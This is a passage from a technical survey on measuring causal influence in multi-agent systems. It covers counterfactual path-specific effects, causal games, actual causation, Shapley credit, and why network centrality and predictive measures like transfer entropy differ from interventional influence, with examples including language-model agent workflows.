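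The calculation also requires chance factors, such as how the patient's body happened to respond, to be the same in all three versions. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that data on what agents and patients usually do can't determine the effect in general, even when combined with data from experiments. They therefore assume that the noise affecting each variable is independent of the noise affecting the others, which rules out hidden common causes. They also assume *noise monotonicity*, which means that each variable's possible values can be ranked so that, whatever the circumstances, a higher draw of the noise never gives a lower-ranked value.

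In the earlier example, where B matches A's choice with probability 0.82, the data could not settle whether, in a run where both chose 1, B would certainly have switched if A had chosen 0, or would have been only about 78% likely to. Under the second assumption, noise monotonicity, the probability is about 78%. The assumption excludes the version in which B certainly switches, because there the same slip raises B's choice when A chooses 0 and lowers it when A chooses 1. Data cannot test the assumption, since Triantafyllou and colleagues also prove that a model satisfying it can reproduce any set of probabilities for the agents and their environment.

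Given the assumptions, their algorithm draws noise values consistent with the recorded run. For each draw, it reruns the model with the alternative action and records how the chosen agents respond, then runs the model again with the original action but with those responses imposed. The estimate is the average result over many draws.

They first tested it on a game in which six simulated agents move through a network and try to finish with two agents on each of three final positions. They knew the correct answers because they had built the game. The estimates were still reasonable when the agents' assumed policies were off by up to 0.05 in the probability of a random move. Assuming a wrong ranking of the possible moves could cause large errors, although exactly reversing the right ranking did little harm.

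The test used simulated runs of sepsis treatment in which the patient died. In these runs, 9,197 single changes of action would each have raised the chance of avoiding the death by at least 0.8. The test also varied how far the simulated clinician trusted the AI. As trust rose, the average effect passing through the clinician fell, reaching zero at full trust, when the clinician accepted everything. The path-specific effect stayed above zero even at full trust. At a trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI's changes had an effect through the clinician greater than 0.75. Much of the apparent benefit of a different recommendation therefore came from the clinician's reaction to it. The test had no known correct answers for comparison, because the simulator supplies probabilities but not the noise behind them. The best evidence for the measure is that it was correctly zero at full trust. Five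 other randomly chosen rankings gave similar results.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, went on to divide the whole effect of an action. In one simulated death, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. Of that 0.82, about 0.37 passed through what the clinician and the AI would have done next, and about 0.45 through the patient's condition. As in the trading example, the effect through the agents is measured forwards and the effect through the patient's condition backwards, so the split could change under the opposite convention.

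### When agents adapt their policies

So far, every agent has kept the same policy and only responded to different events. But an agent may choose a different policy if it knows that someone has changed another agent. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) represents this with *causal games*, which add a variable for each policy to the causal graph and draw arrows from each policy to the decisions it governs. There can also be arrows from one policy to another, because an agent may choose its policy based on what it expects others to do.

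A *post-policy* intervention happens after the agents have settled on their policies, so they cannot revise them in response. A *pre-policy* intervention happens earlier, and the agents know about it when they choose their policies. The same change can have very different effects in the two cases.

A deterrence game from Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, illustrates this. One agent, the deterrer, threatens to retaliate if attacked, but may be bluffing. An adversary decides whether to attack without knowing whether the threat is a bluff. Each cell lists the deterrer's payoff first.

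| | Adversary attacks | Adversary holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrer will retaliate | −1000, −1000 | 1, −1 |
| Deterrer is bluffing | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the deterrer is bluffing and the adversary, expecting this, attacks. Neither would gain by changing its own choice alone, so this is a *Nash equilibrium*. Now someone reprogrammes the deterrer so that it will certainly retaliate. If the adversary's policy is already fixed, it still attacks, so the effect on its action is zero and both sides lose 1,000. If the adversary learns of the change before choosing its policy, it holds back, because losing 1 is better than losing 1,000. The probability of an attack then falls from 1 to 0, the largest effect possible.

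The size of the effect also depends on the initial probability of retaliation. If the adversary knows that the deterrer will retaliate with probability p, the expected payoff is (1 − p) − 1000p for attacking and −p for holding back. Attacking is better only when p is below 1 in 1,000. An announced increase from 0 to 1% would therefore end the attacks, and a further increase from 1% to 100% would not change the adversary's behavior.

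Adaptation can also cancel an influence, as in a job market that Hammond and colleagues analyse. Half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy, and a firm can see only whether a worker went to university. A job is worth 5 to a worker, and going to university reduces that payoff by 1 for a hard-working worker and by 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. In one equilibrium the firm hires only graduates, so both types of worker all go to university and all get jobs.

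Suppose a lottery now sends a random half of the workers to university. If the firm's policy stays fixed, the half without degrees get no job, and hiring falls from 100% to 50%. If the firm knows about the lottery, it realises that it can no longer learn anything about a worker from a degree. Its average payoff is 0.5 from hiring a random worker and −0.5 from rejecting one, so it hires everybody. The workers' choice of university therefore has a large effect on hiring if the firm can't adapt, but no effect if it can.

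When a game has several equilibria, a causal question about it may have several answers. In Hammond and colleagues' example, if the worker is forced to attend university without the firm's knowledge, the worker's expected payoff can be as low as −1.5 or as high as 3.5, depending on which equilibrium the two were in. One can still ask whether a change would help the worker in every equilibrium. The framework also needs a rule for how agents choose their policies. The usual rule is that each agent does the best it can given the others' policies, but the framework allows other rules, such as settling for a good enough result. If the assumed rule is wrong, the prediction of how agents adapt will be wrong too.

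The original causal games framework treats an intervention as known to everyone or to nobody. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends it to interventions that only some agents know about. It also covers commitment, where an agent gains an advantage by fixing its policy before the game begins. For example, a deterrer could publicly give up the option to bluff.

The practical danger in measuring influence is using the results of one kind of intervention to predict the effects of the other. Secretly changing a few of A's actions shows how B's current policy responds. If A is replaced permanently and B learns from experience, B has time to discover the change and adjust. In the deterrence game, the secret test would show no influence of the deterrer on the adversary, even though a permanent, public change would have stopped the attacks.

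### The cause of a single outcome

Knowing an agent's average influence is not enough to tell whether it caused a particular event. Suppose agents A and B monitor a server, which shuts down if at least one of them orders it to. B gives the order in half of all runs, independently of A, so A's average causal effect on the shutdown is 0.5. In one run, both give the order at the same moment. If either one alone had stayed silent, the server would still have shut down. This is *overdetermination*, in which each agent's action is enough to produce the outcome.

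Lawyers have long used the *but-for test*, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. By this test, neither agent caused the shutdown in this run. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a related failure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, so the test does not count her throw as a cause, even though it clearly was. This is *preemption*, in which one cause produces the outcome and prevents another from producing it.

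Halpern and Judea Pearl had proposed a definition of *actual causation*, meaning the causation of particular events, in 2001. It allows us to imagine that Billy had not thrown, in which case Suzy's throw makes all the difference. Without further restrictions, the same move would also make Billy a cause, and finding the right restrictions proved difficult. Halpern's 2015 version is simpler. An event, or a combination of events, is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

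- The event and the outcome both happened.
- With some set of other variables held at the values they actually had, changing the event would have prevented the outcome.
- No smaller part of the event meets the second condition.

In the bottle example, we hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value, which is no. If we then take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because taking it away leaves the bottle broken no matter which variables we hold at their actual values.

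In the overdetermined shutdown, A's order is not a cause by itself, because B's actual order would have shut down the server anyway. Changing both orders would have kept the server running, but changing only one would not, so the cause is the pair of orders. Halpern calls each order *part of a cause*, and he suggests that what people ordinarily call a cause is often such a part. The 2001 definition would have counted each order as a cause by itself.

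Another common approach holds a group responsible for an outcome if the group had a strategy to prevent it. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) relates this approach to Halpern's definition. Both approaches give the same result for the shutdown, because neither agent could have kept the server running given what the other did, but together they could have.

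One problem with the definition is that its result depends on which variables the model includes. If the model leaves out whose rock hits the bottle, Suzy and Billy play identical parts, so the result is the same for both. The same problem arises if logs record only that A and B ordered a shutdown, not which order took effect, because nobody can then tell overdetermination from preemption.

A deeper objection is that nobody knows whether this definition is right. *What caused what?* (2017) notes that counterexamples have raised doubts about how generally the Halpern–Pearl approach applies. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's original account. He compares twelve formal definitions, one of them equivalent to Halpern's latest, and prefers a definition based on what is sufficient for an outcome. Halpern says he knows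 of no convincing way to show that any definition is right, and that one can only hope to show it is useful.

Definitions based on sufficiency lead to a different conclusion about the shutdown. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes one family of them, in which a cause is a necessary element of some set of events that suffices for the outcome. A's order was enough on its own, so A is a full cause, and so is B. This difference from Halpern would matter under a rule that penalised causes but not parts of causes.

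Halpern's definition also does not measure how much each agent contributed. In an example from Kerkhove and colleagues, a car with a distracted driver approaches an obstacle. A detector spots the obstacle and signals to a driving assistant, which brakes. If either the detector or the assistant had been missing, there would have been a collision. Each is a complete cause of the car's safety, so the definition gives no basis for dividing the credit.

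### Dividing an outcome among several agents

The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, is the usual tool for dividing credit. The agents join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the outcome when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the overdetermined shutdown, the first agent to join gets all the credit and the second gets none, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

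With Shapley values, two agents that together caused a shutdown no longer both score zero. Weinberg (2025) points out in *MACIE* that the shares always add up to the total, agents that play the same part get the same share, and an agent that never makes a difference gets nothing. Triantafyllou and colleagues use Shapley values in their later paper to divide the part of an effect that passes through agents.

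But equal shares can arise in very different situations. The table compares three ways A and B might shut down the server, assuming the Shapley calculation depends only on whether the server ends up shut down.

| Case | Removing one agent | Cause by Halpern's definition | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either order is enough, and they arrive together | Changes nothing | The two orders together | ½ and ½ |
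| The server needs both orders | Prevents the shutdown | Each order separately | ½ and ½ |
| Either order is enough, but A's takes effect first | Changes nothing | A's order | ½ and ½ |

Someone who wants to prevent the next shutdown needs to know which case applies. Muting one agent will work if the server needs both orders, but not if either order will do. Shapley values alone don't show which case applies, although the group outcomes used to calculate them do distinguish the second case from the other two. Exact Shapley values are also hard to calculate for many agents, because k agents form 2^k possible groups and the calculation requires the outcome for each one. For 20 agents, that is more than a million groups.

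A different approach is to measure the influence of groups directly. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, do this for robots and pedestrians that share a space. They count how many moves an agent can make without a collision, then count again with the members of a group following a default action, which in their study is to stay still. The influence of the group is

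reduction = (n₀ − n) / n₀

where n is the number of safe moves in the actual situation and n₀ is the number if the group had followed the default. (A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero.)

In one scenario, a robot crosses the paths of seven pedestrians. The robot and one of the pedestrians block the same two moves of another pedestrian. If either had stayed still, the other would still have blocked both moves, so each scores zero individually. As a group, they remove two moves. George and colleagues call this *coupled influence*. They also define *mediated influence*, where an agent has no effect alone but adds to the effect of a group that already has one. The robot restricts only three pedestrians when measured individually, but it helps restrict all seven when groups are included.

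To avoid attributing an effect to every nearby agent, the algorithm searches for the smallest groups that have an effect. It starts with single agents, moves on to larger groups, and then checks which others add to the influence of those it has already found. In simulations with eight agents, group effects were most common when the agents crossed an intersection aggressively, and became rarer as the agents got further apart.

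The method depends heavily on the default action. An agent that stays still is following the default, so it always scores zero, even if it is blocking the only exit. The measure is also based on the moves an agent could make rather than the moves it makes, so a pedestrian who had no intention of moving still counts as restricted when others close in. George and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations use a simple grid and agents that don't adapt to each other. They also set aside intention and knowledge, which matter for moral responsibility.

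Agents may also adapt to the method for assigning responsibility. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that weigh their expected rewards against the responsibility they might incur. For such agents, announcing a rule for sharing blame is a pre-policy intervention. If the two monitoring agents knew that the but-for test would decide who was to blame, each could order a needless shutdown without risk of blame whenever it expected the other to do the same.

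## Why a central position in a network is not influence

Measuring influence by intervention requires changing what an agent does, or having a model good enough to calculate what would happen if the agent acted differently. A map of who follows, messages or cites whom is usually much easier to get, and software can calculate every agent's centrality score from it in seconds. In some systems an agent's centrality exactly equals the effect of intervening on that agent, but in others with the same map, the most central agent has no influence at all.

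### What centrality measures calculate

The table describes five common measures. Each ranks agents correctly by influence only if effects travel through the network in a particular way.

| Centrality | How to calculate an agent's score | How effects would have to travel |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Count its links, or add up their weights | Only to direct contacts, and equally along every link |
| Closeness | Add up its distances to all other agents and take the inverse | Along shortest paths, fading with distance |
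| Betweenness | For each pair of other agents, find the share of shortest paths between them that pass through it, then add up the shares | Along shortest paths, with agents on the way able to change or block what passes |
| Eigenvector | Make its score proportional to the sum of its contacts' scores | Along routes of every length, with very little fading |
| Katz | Count all routes that start from it, including those that revisit agents, and multiply by α for each step | Along every route, fading by the same factor α at each step |

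Eigenvector centrality sounds circular, because each agent's score depends on its contacts' scores. But the scores are simply the solution to a set of equations,

v_i = (1/λ) Σ w_ij v_j

where w_ij is the weight of the link between i and j. In a connected network, only one value of λ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of weights, allows every score to be positive. If the links have a direction, one must also decide whether to count those that lead out of an agent or those that lead into it.

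The measures can disagree even on a small network, such as two groups of three agents with D between them:

```
A           F
| \       / |
|  C--D--E  |
| /       \ |
B           G
```

C and E rank first by degree, with three links each, and by eigenvector centrality. D has only two links but ranks first by betweenness, because nine pairs of agents can reach each other only through D, compared with eight for C. D also ranks first by closeness, since its distances to the other agents total 10 and C's total 11. Deciding whether C or D has more influence therefore takes some knowledge of how the agents respond to one another.

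### When centrality is right

Suppose each agent's state is a number, such as how much it trades, and depends on the others' states through a linear equation:

x = αWx + u

Here x lists the agents' states, u lists the inputs they receive from outside the group, and W_ij is the true causal weight of agent j on agent i. The solution is x = (I − αW)⁻¹u, where I is the identity matrix. Adding 1 to agent j's input changes agent i's state by the entry in row i and column j of the inverse. The total effect on the group, including j itself, is the sum of column j.

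This column sum is a Katz score. The inverse expands into I + αW + α²W² + α³W³ + …, where each term adds up the routes one step longer than those in the term before. For example, suppose A affects B and B affects C, with weights of 1 and α = 0.5. Adding 1 to A's input raises A by 1, B by 0.5 and C by 0.25, for a total of 1.75. Adding 1 to B's input instead gives a total of 1.5, and adding 1 to C's gives 1. The score also accounts for loops. If A and B each respond to half of the other's state, adding 1 to A's input eventually raises A by 1.33 and B by 0.67, because some of A's change comes back through B.

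*The Decay of Impact with Network Distance in Linear Diffusion Processes* (Murray-Watters, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this model underlies much of the work on social networks, including the Katz score, Google's PageRank, and a well-known model of how opinions form in groups. The effects stay finite only if α is below 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of W, because above that agents amplify each other without limit.

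The size of α also determines which simpler centrality works. If α is small, almost all of an agent's effect on others is on its direct contacts, so its weighted degree gives nearly the right ranking. If α is close to the limit, long routes dominate. Murray-Watters and colleagues prove that j's effect on i is then approximately

(αλ)^d / (1 − αλ) × (i's tendency to receive) × (j's tendency to send)

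where d is the distance between them and both tendencies are forms of eigenvector centrality. In friendship networks from schools and other educational settings, the approximation was usually close to the exact solution. This test compares two calculations from the same model, so it supports the shortcut without showing that the students actually influenced one another in this way.

A second case where centrality is right is repeated opinion averaging. In each round, three agents replace their opinions with a weighted average of everyone's, using these weights:

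| | Agent 1's opinion | Agent 2's opinion | Agent 3's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three agents converge to a consensus equal to 0.25 times agent 1's starting opinion, plus 0.5 times agent 2's, plus 0.25 times agent 3's. This is because the weighted sum stays the same from round to round and, once all three agree, equals their shared opinion. Nudging the starting opinion of agent 1, 2 or 3 by 1 therefore shifts the consensus by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.25, respectively. These numbers are also the agents' eigenvector centralities, calculated from the attention each agent receives, so centrality exactly predicts the effect of a nudge.

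But suppose someone fixes one agent's opinion permanently. The other two keep averaging it into their own, and no other opinion is fixed, so they end up agreeing with it. This happens whichever agent is chosen, so all three are equally influential under this intervention. The right ranking depends on whether one plans to nudge an agent's opinion once or fix it permanently.

An agent's influence also depends on how long one waits before measuring it. Suppose all three agents start at 0 and someone fixes agent 2's opinion at 1. After five rounds, the other two have both reached 0.97. If someone fixes agent 1's opinion at 1 instead, agent 2 has reached only 0.61 by then and agent 3 only 0.45. A stubborn agent in a central position moves the others faster, but its position doesn't change the final result.

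### Agents with evidence of their own

A stubborn agent wins everyone over in this example because the others never learn anything new. *Causal Influences over Social Learning Networks* (Kayaalp and Sayed, 2023) studies agents that also receive outside evidence as they try to work out which of several hypotheses is true. In each round, they update their beliefs on their own evidence using Bayes' rule, then average them with their neighbours' beliefs. To measure one agent's influence on another, Kayaalp and Sayed fix the first agent's belief permanently and calculate how much the second agent's eventual confidence in the truth falls as a result.

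The calculation is simplest if every agent listens to all the others and they all use the same weights. With two hypotheses, and agent m's belief fixed at 50–50, its influence on each other agent is

influence = 1 / (1 + e^S), where S = (1/v_m) Σ v_k d_k

The sum runs over all agents except m. The weight v_k is agent k's centrality, and d_k measures how well its evidence distinguishes the true hypothesis from the false one. An agent's influence therefore rises with its own centrality and falls if the others are well informed.

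Equally central agents can differ in influence. Suppose three agents have equal weights of 1/3, only agent 1 receives evidence, and d = 0.6. Fixing agent 2's belief gives S = 0.6 and an influence of about 0.35. Fixing agent 1's belief gives S = 0 and an influence of 0.5, because it also cuts off the group's only source of evidence. The links are symmetrical, so any centrality measure calculated from them gives all three agents the same score.

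Kayaalp and Sayed also analyze a ring in which each agent listens only to itself and the agent before it. Influence fades along the ring, faster when it passes through well-informed agents, and is weaker if agents put more weight on their own beliefs.

Kayaalp and Sayed's ranking method, *CausalRank*, calculates every agent's effect on every other agent and then computes eigenvector centrality from the resulting table, so the links it uses are causal effects instead of contacts. In a simulated network of 11 agents, ordinary eigenvector centrality rated two agents too high and the most influential agent too low. When two agents received correlated evidence, the correlation between their beliefs changed but their calculated effects on each other did not.

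They also added fake followers to a randomly chosen agent. The fakes greatly changed its rank by follower count, but its average rank under CausalRank stayed close to 6, the middle position among the 11 real agents.

Kayaalp and Sayed then applied the method to 20 Twitter accounts that posted about cryptocurrency, using a language model to score how favourable each post was to Bitcoin. The method ranked Elon Musk's account first. An account with only 1,167 followers had a high eigenvector centrality, mainly because Musk followed it, but a low causal score. They suggest that this can happen when an account mostly repeats what its neighbours post.

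The Twitter result is more an illustration than a test. It depends on the assumption that users average opinions as the model describes and give equal weight to every account they follow. Nobody knows the correct ranking of these accounts, although Kayaalp and Sayed chose a group in which the most influential one seemed obvious.

### How a map of links can mislead

So far, W has contained the true causal weights, or at least the attention that agents give one another. A map of links usually records something else, such as contact. Suppose ten agents comment on A's posts but never change their behaviour as a result. The true weights are all zero, so pushing A affects only A. But if an analyst fills in W from the comments, the formula will rank A as the most influential agent in the group. A map based on similar behaviour has the same problem, and even a real link between similar agents may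 exist because they were already alike (homophily).

Links can also point in the opposite direction to influence. On a map of who follows whom, an arrow from A to B usually means that A reads B, so influence would run from B to A. In the earlier chain, where A affects B and B affects C, reversing the arrows gives C a Katz score of 1.75 and A a score of 1, so the agent with the most influence ranks last.

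Even if a network map has the right links and directions, agents may not respond equally. An agent whose ten contacts each shift by 0.02 has a total effect of 0.2, while an agent whose two contacts each shift by 0.4 has a total effect of 0.8. Activity is no better a guide to influence than the number of contacts. *Influence Estimation on Social Media Networks Using Causal Inference* (2018) estimates how outcomes on Twitter differ with exposure to an account, after removing the effects of popularity and community membership. It reports that accounts that tweet little can be highly influential, and that accounts that tweet a lot can have little influence.

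In the extreme case, agents ignore the messages they receive. If C and E never act on D's messages in the network with two groups, D has no influence on anyone, even though it ranks first in betweenness and closeness. If D reads C's messages but always writes its own report from scratch, C can't influence E, though D still may. Li, Li and Zhou's findings on Moltbook suggest that this is a realistic concern for language-model agents.

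Some behaviour spreads only with reinforcement. Suppose an agent adopts a new practice once two of its contacts have done so. Two adopters who share the same four contacts will convert all four, while two more popular adopters with twenty contacts each, none of them shared, will convert nobody. *Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions* argues that most popular centrality measures implicitly treat a single contact as enough, because they rely on ordinary path length. This would explain puzzling findings in which people with low centrality spread a behaviour further than people with high centrality. The article proposes new measures of path length and centrality that account for how many connections join two parts of a network.

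### Comparing centrality with known effects

In real networks the true effects are usually unknown, so researchers often test centrality on simulated systems. Dablander and Hinne generated random causal graphs of four types, with 10 to 50 variables and a wide range of densities. Each variable was a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. For each graph they simulated 5,000 observations, then used only these data to estimate a network in which a link means that two variables remain correlated after accounting for all the others. They calculated each variable's degree, weighted degree, closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality in the estimated network, and compared each centrality with the strength of the variable's outgoing arrows, using the arrow-cutting measure from Janzing and colleagues. They repeated each configuration 500 times.

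The average rank correlation between centrality and causal strength was mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The middle 80% of individual results ranged from about −0.1 to 0.7. In graphs of 30 or more variables, the correlation fell as the graphs became denser and eventually turned negative, so more central variables tended to be less influential. In most configurations, the most central variable was no more likely to be the most influential than a variable chosen at random.

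A graph with three variables helps explain this. Suppose A and B both affect C, and there are no other arrows. A and B are independent, but conditioning on C makes them correlated because C is a collider. The estimated network therefore links all three pairs, and C looks as central as A and B although it affects nothing. Dablander and Hinne think the correlation between centrality and causal influence turns negative in dense graphs because variables at the end of causal chains have many causes, which raises their centrality.

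Eigenvector centrality was the exception. Its correlation with causal strength rose with density, and it was better at identifying the most influential variable. But this depended on the weights in the simulated equations. In the main simulations, the weights had an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so nearly three quarters of the effects were positive. When Dablander and Hinne lowered the average to zero, the steep rise disappeared, and the other measures' decline with density became pronounced only at about 80 variables. They consider an average of 0.3 more realistic than zero but have no strong view about the right value.

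Their nodes are variables, such as symptoms of depression or activity in brain regions, not agents. The causal graphs contain no feedback, though feedback is common among agents. The causal score counts only a variable's direct arrows, so it underrates variables that act through long chains. A centrality measure that captured these indirect effects would therefore look worse than it is. The results apply most directly to maps of agents drawn from correlated behaviour. They are weaker evidence about maps of followers or messages, where the links come from actual contact and their direction is known.

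Lee, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Finding influential subjects in a network using a causal framework*, ask whose treatment would do the most good across a whole network of people if a health programme could treat only one of them. They define a person's influence as the average outcome for everyone in the network if only that person were treated, so any effect on the person treated counts too.

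*Paper review* (Kim, 2024), a set of seminar slides on the article, explains when three centrality measures give the right ranking. Out-degree is right if treatment has the same effect on every direct contact and no effect on anyone else. Betweenness is right if one person's effect on another is proportional to the share of shortest paths to the second person that pass through the first. *Diffusion centrality*, which is like a Katz score but stops after a fixed number of steps, is right if effects fade by the same factor at each step up to that limit. In all three cases, treatment must also have the same direct effect on everyone who receives it.

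Lee and colleagues simulated each of these three kinds of spread on a network of 277 people in Athens, made up of people who inject drugs and their contacts. They ran 500 versions of each simulation, changing some of the links at random. The table gives the average rank correlation between each centrality and true influence.

| How effects spread | Degree | Betweenness | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
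| Equally to every direct contact | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| According to shortest paths | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Along all routes of up to five steps, fading at each | 0.94 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores are guaranteed by construction. In the other cases, using the wrong centrality lowered the correlation slightly when degree and diffusion were swapped, and by much more when betweenness and diffusion were. Every centrality did much better than a random ranking, whose correlation was about zero. However, the simulations favoured centrality, because effects travelled only through the recorded network and everyone responded equally strongly. They did not test how centrality performs when the recorded links are wrong or some people ignore their contacts.

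In the real study, researchers gave 29 of the participants an alert about HIV and asked six months later about sharing injection equipment. Kim points out that an effect could easily spread beyond direct contacts in six months, and that the alert could change who associates with whom. So a person's centrality at the start might be a poor guide to their influence even if effects did travel along the links.

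### Centrality in language-model workflows

*CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) compares centrality with an intervention-based method across 30 workflows, each made up of several language-model agents. The workflows covered 230 types of task. Ten were sequential chains, in which each agent passes its output to the next. Ten had an orchestrator that decides at each point which agent to call. The other ten had a router that reads the user's query and sends it down one of several fixed chains.

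CAIR uses a language model to replace one agent's output with a valid response that is as different as possible from the original. It then runs the rest of the workflow and measures how much the meaning of the final output changed, adjusting for how much the agent's own output was altered. It also measures how much the sequence of active agents changed. CAIR therefore measures an agent's influence on the workflow's result, not on any particular agent.

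The table shows how often each method picked the same top agent as a reference ranking.

| Workflow | Random choice | Betweenness | Eigenvector | CAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 19% | 29% | 48% | 35% |
| Orchestrator | 17% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Router | 12% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Overall | 16% | 43% | 49% | 76% |

CAIR's large overall advantage over centrality in identifying the top agent comes entirely from router workflows. With an orchestrator, all three methods always identified the top agent correctly, and in sequential chains eigenvector centrality did best. Giloni and colleagues explain that centrality describes the whole architecture, whereas which agents run in a router workflow depends on the query. In a chain, the architecture is fixed and agents near the end have more influence on the final output by every method, so position is informative. CAIR was still better at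 identifying the top two agents in a chain, with 84% agreement compared with 57% for eigenvector centrality.

The reference ranking is the main weakness of this comparison. Giloni and colleagues had no correct answers to test against, so they recorded 150 runs of each type of task and trained a statistical model to predict the final output from what each agent had added to its input. They then used SHAP, a standard method, to rank the agents by how much each contributed to the model's predictions. They did not change any agent's output to produce this ranking, so it measures how well the agents' outputs predict the result.

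An agent could therefore rank highly even if later agents ignore its output, because the query's topic shapes both that output and the final one. An agent whose output hardly varied across the recorded runs would rank low, even if changing that output would transform the result. The 76% measures CAIR's agreement with a predictive ranking, not its accuracy about influence. When the two rankings disagreed, people who compared them usually found CAIR's closer to their own view of which agents mattered.

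A practical test avoids some of these problems. Giloni and colleagues applied filters for toxic output to the half of the agents that CAIR ranked highest, instead of to all of them. This cut the running time by 28% and made the filters 5% less effective. Choosing the agents by the reference ranking saved about as much time but made the filters 11% less effective. They did not try choosing agents by centrality, so the test doesn't show whether a simple map of the workflow would have worked as well.

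### Centrality as a cheap guide

Centrality could still help in deciding where to look first. Much of the evidence for this comes from models of how things spread. *Top influencers can be identified universally by combining classical centralities* makes the case with 60 networks, including school friendships, institutional emails and file-sharing systems, reversing links where necessary to follow the flow of information. But a spreading model sends everything along the recorded links, so good results show that centrality can replace a long simulation, not that the simulation matches what people or software agents would do.

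Some of the models themselves have better support. Murray-Watters and colleagues cite experiments by the sociologist Noah Friedkin and others in which people's attitudes in groups changed much as the linear model predicts. Where a model like this holds and the weights come from measured responses, a Katz score soundly estimates the effect of a push. The results for sequential and orchestrated workflows also suggest that position is a reasonable first guess at influence for software agents with a fixed order or a single coordinator, although those results rely on the same predictive reference ranking.

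Evidence from trials is harder to find. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* (Buchanan, Katenka and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial in the United States and Thailand that trained some people who inject drugs to educate their contacts. The educators' reported rate of risky behaviour was 35% lower than that of contacts in groups without a trained educator. This figure combines the effect of the training on the educators with any benefit of belonging to a group with a trained educator. The comparison was between groups with and without training, not between central and peripheral educators, so it can't show whether choosing central people would have helped.

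Buchanan and colleagues say that researchers still need to develop randomised studies that measure the influence of individuals in a network. Estimating influence from a single snapshot of a network requires strong assumptions about how an intervention affects the group, and the estimates will be biased if those assumptions are wrong or if there is an unmeasured common cause.

With software agents, it is often feasible to test whether central agents have more influence. Someone who can test only 100 of 10,000 agents might choose 50 by centrality and 50 at random, change what each of them does, and measure how the others respond. If the central agents have clearly larger effects, centrality is a sensible way to choose the next ones to test. If the random agents have effects just as large, centrality is not helping to find influential agents, and testing only central agents would not have shown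 this.

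## Why correlated or predictable behaviour is not influence

An analyst without a reliable map of links can still record what the agents do and check whether one agent's behaviour predicts another's. This is more direct evidence of influence than a centrality score, which depends only on how the agents are connected. But one agent's behaviour can perfectly predict another's without affecting it, and observing an agent that completely controls another may not improve predictions of what the other will do.

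### Mutual information, Granger causality and transfer entropy

The ordinary correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so it can miss other patterns. Suppose A sells, holds or buys with equal probability, coded as −1, 0 and 1, and B sends an alert whenever A trades in either direction. The correlation is zero, yet A's action determines B's. Mutual information picks up dependence of any form:

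I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] = H(B) − H(B | A)

H(B) is the *entropy* of B's action, or its uncertainty in bits. H(B | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know A's action. In this example the mutual information is 0.92 bits, which is all the uncertainty about B's action. Mutual information also works for actions with no numerical order, such as a choice of message. But I(A; B) always equals I(B; A), so we can't use it to tell which agent affects the other.

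*Time-delayed mutual information* compares A's action with B's next action, so it has a direction. It can still mislead if B has habits. If A posts every Thursday and B sells every Friday, A's posts predict B's sales even if B would have sold without them. Granger causality and transfer entropy address this by measuring how much A's past improves a prediction of B's next action that already uses B's own past.

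Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, compares two linear regressions. One predicts B's next action from B's past, and the other from the pasts of both agents:

GC(A → B) = ln [ error variance using B's past / error variance using both pasts ]

If A's past doesn't help, the result is zero. If leaving A out raises the variance of the errors from 1 to 1.5, it is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Transfer entropy makes the same comparison with entropy, so it doesn't assume that the relationship is linear:

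TE(A → B) = H(B's next action | B's past) − H(B's next action | B's past and A's past)

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, prove that Granger causality is exactly twice the transfer entropy in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) when all the variables are jointly Gaussian. Outside the Gaussian case, transfer entropy can pick up patterns that a linear regression misses, but it is harder to estimate and to test for significance. Barnett and colleagues say that only perturbing a system and observing the consequences can unambiguously identify its physical causal structure, so Granger causality, despite its name, cannot do this.

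Analysts can also add the pasts of other agents to both sides of the comparison. The result is *conditional transfer entropy*, also known as causation entropy. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) shows that transfer entropy without this conditioning produces many false links in tree-shaped networks. Conditioning can't correct for a common cause that nobody recorded.

### How prediction and influence come apart

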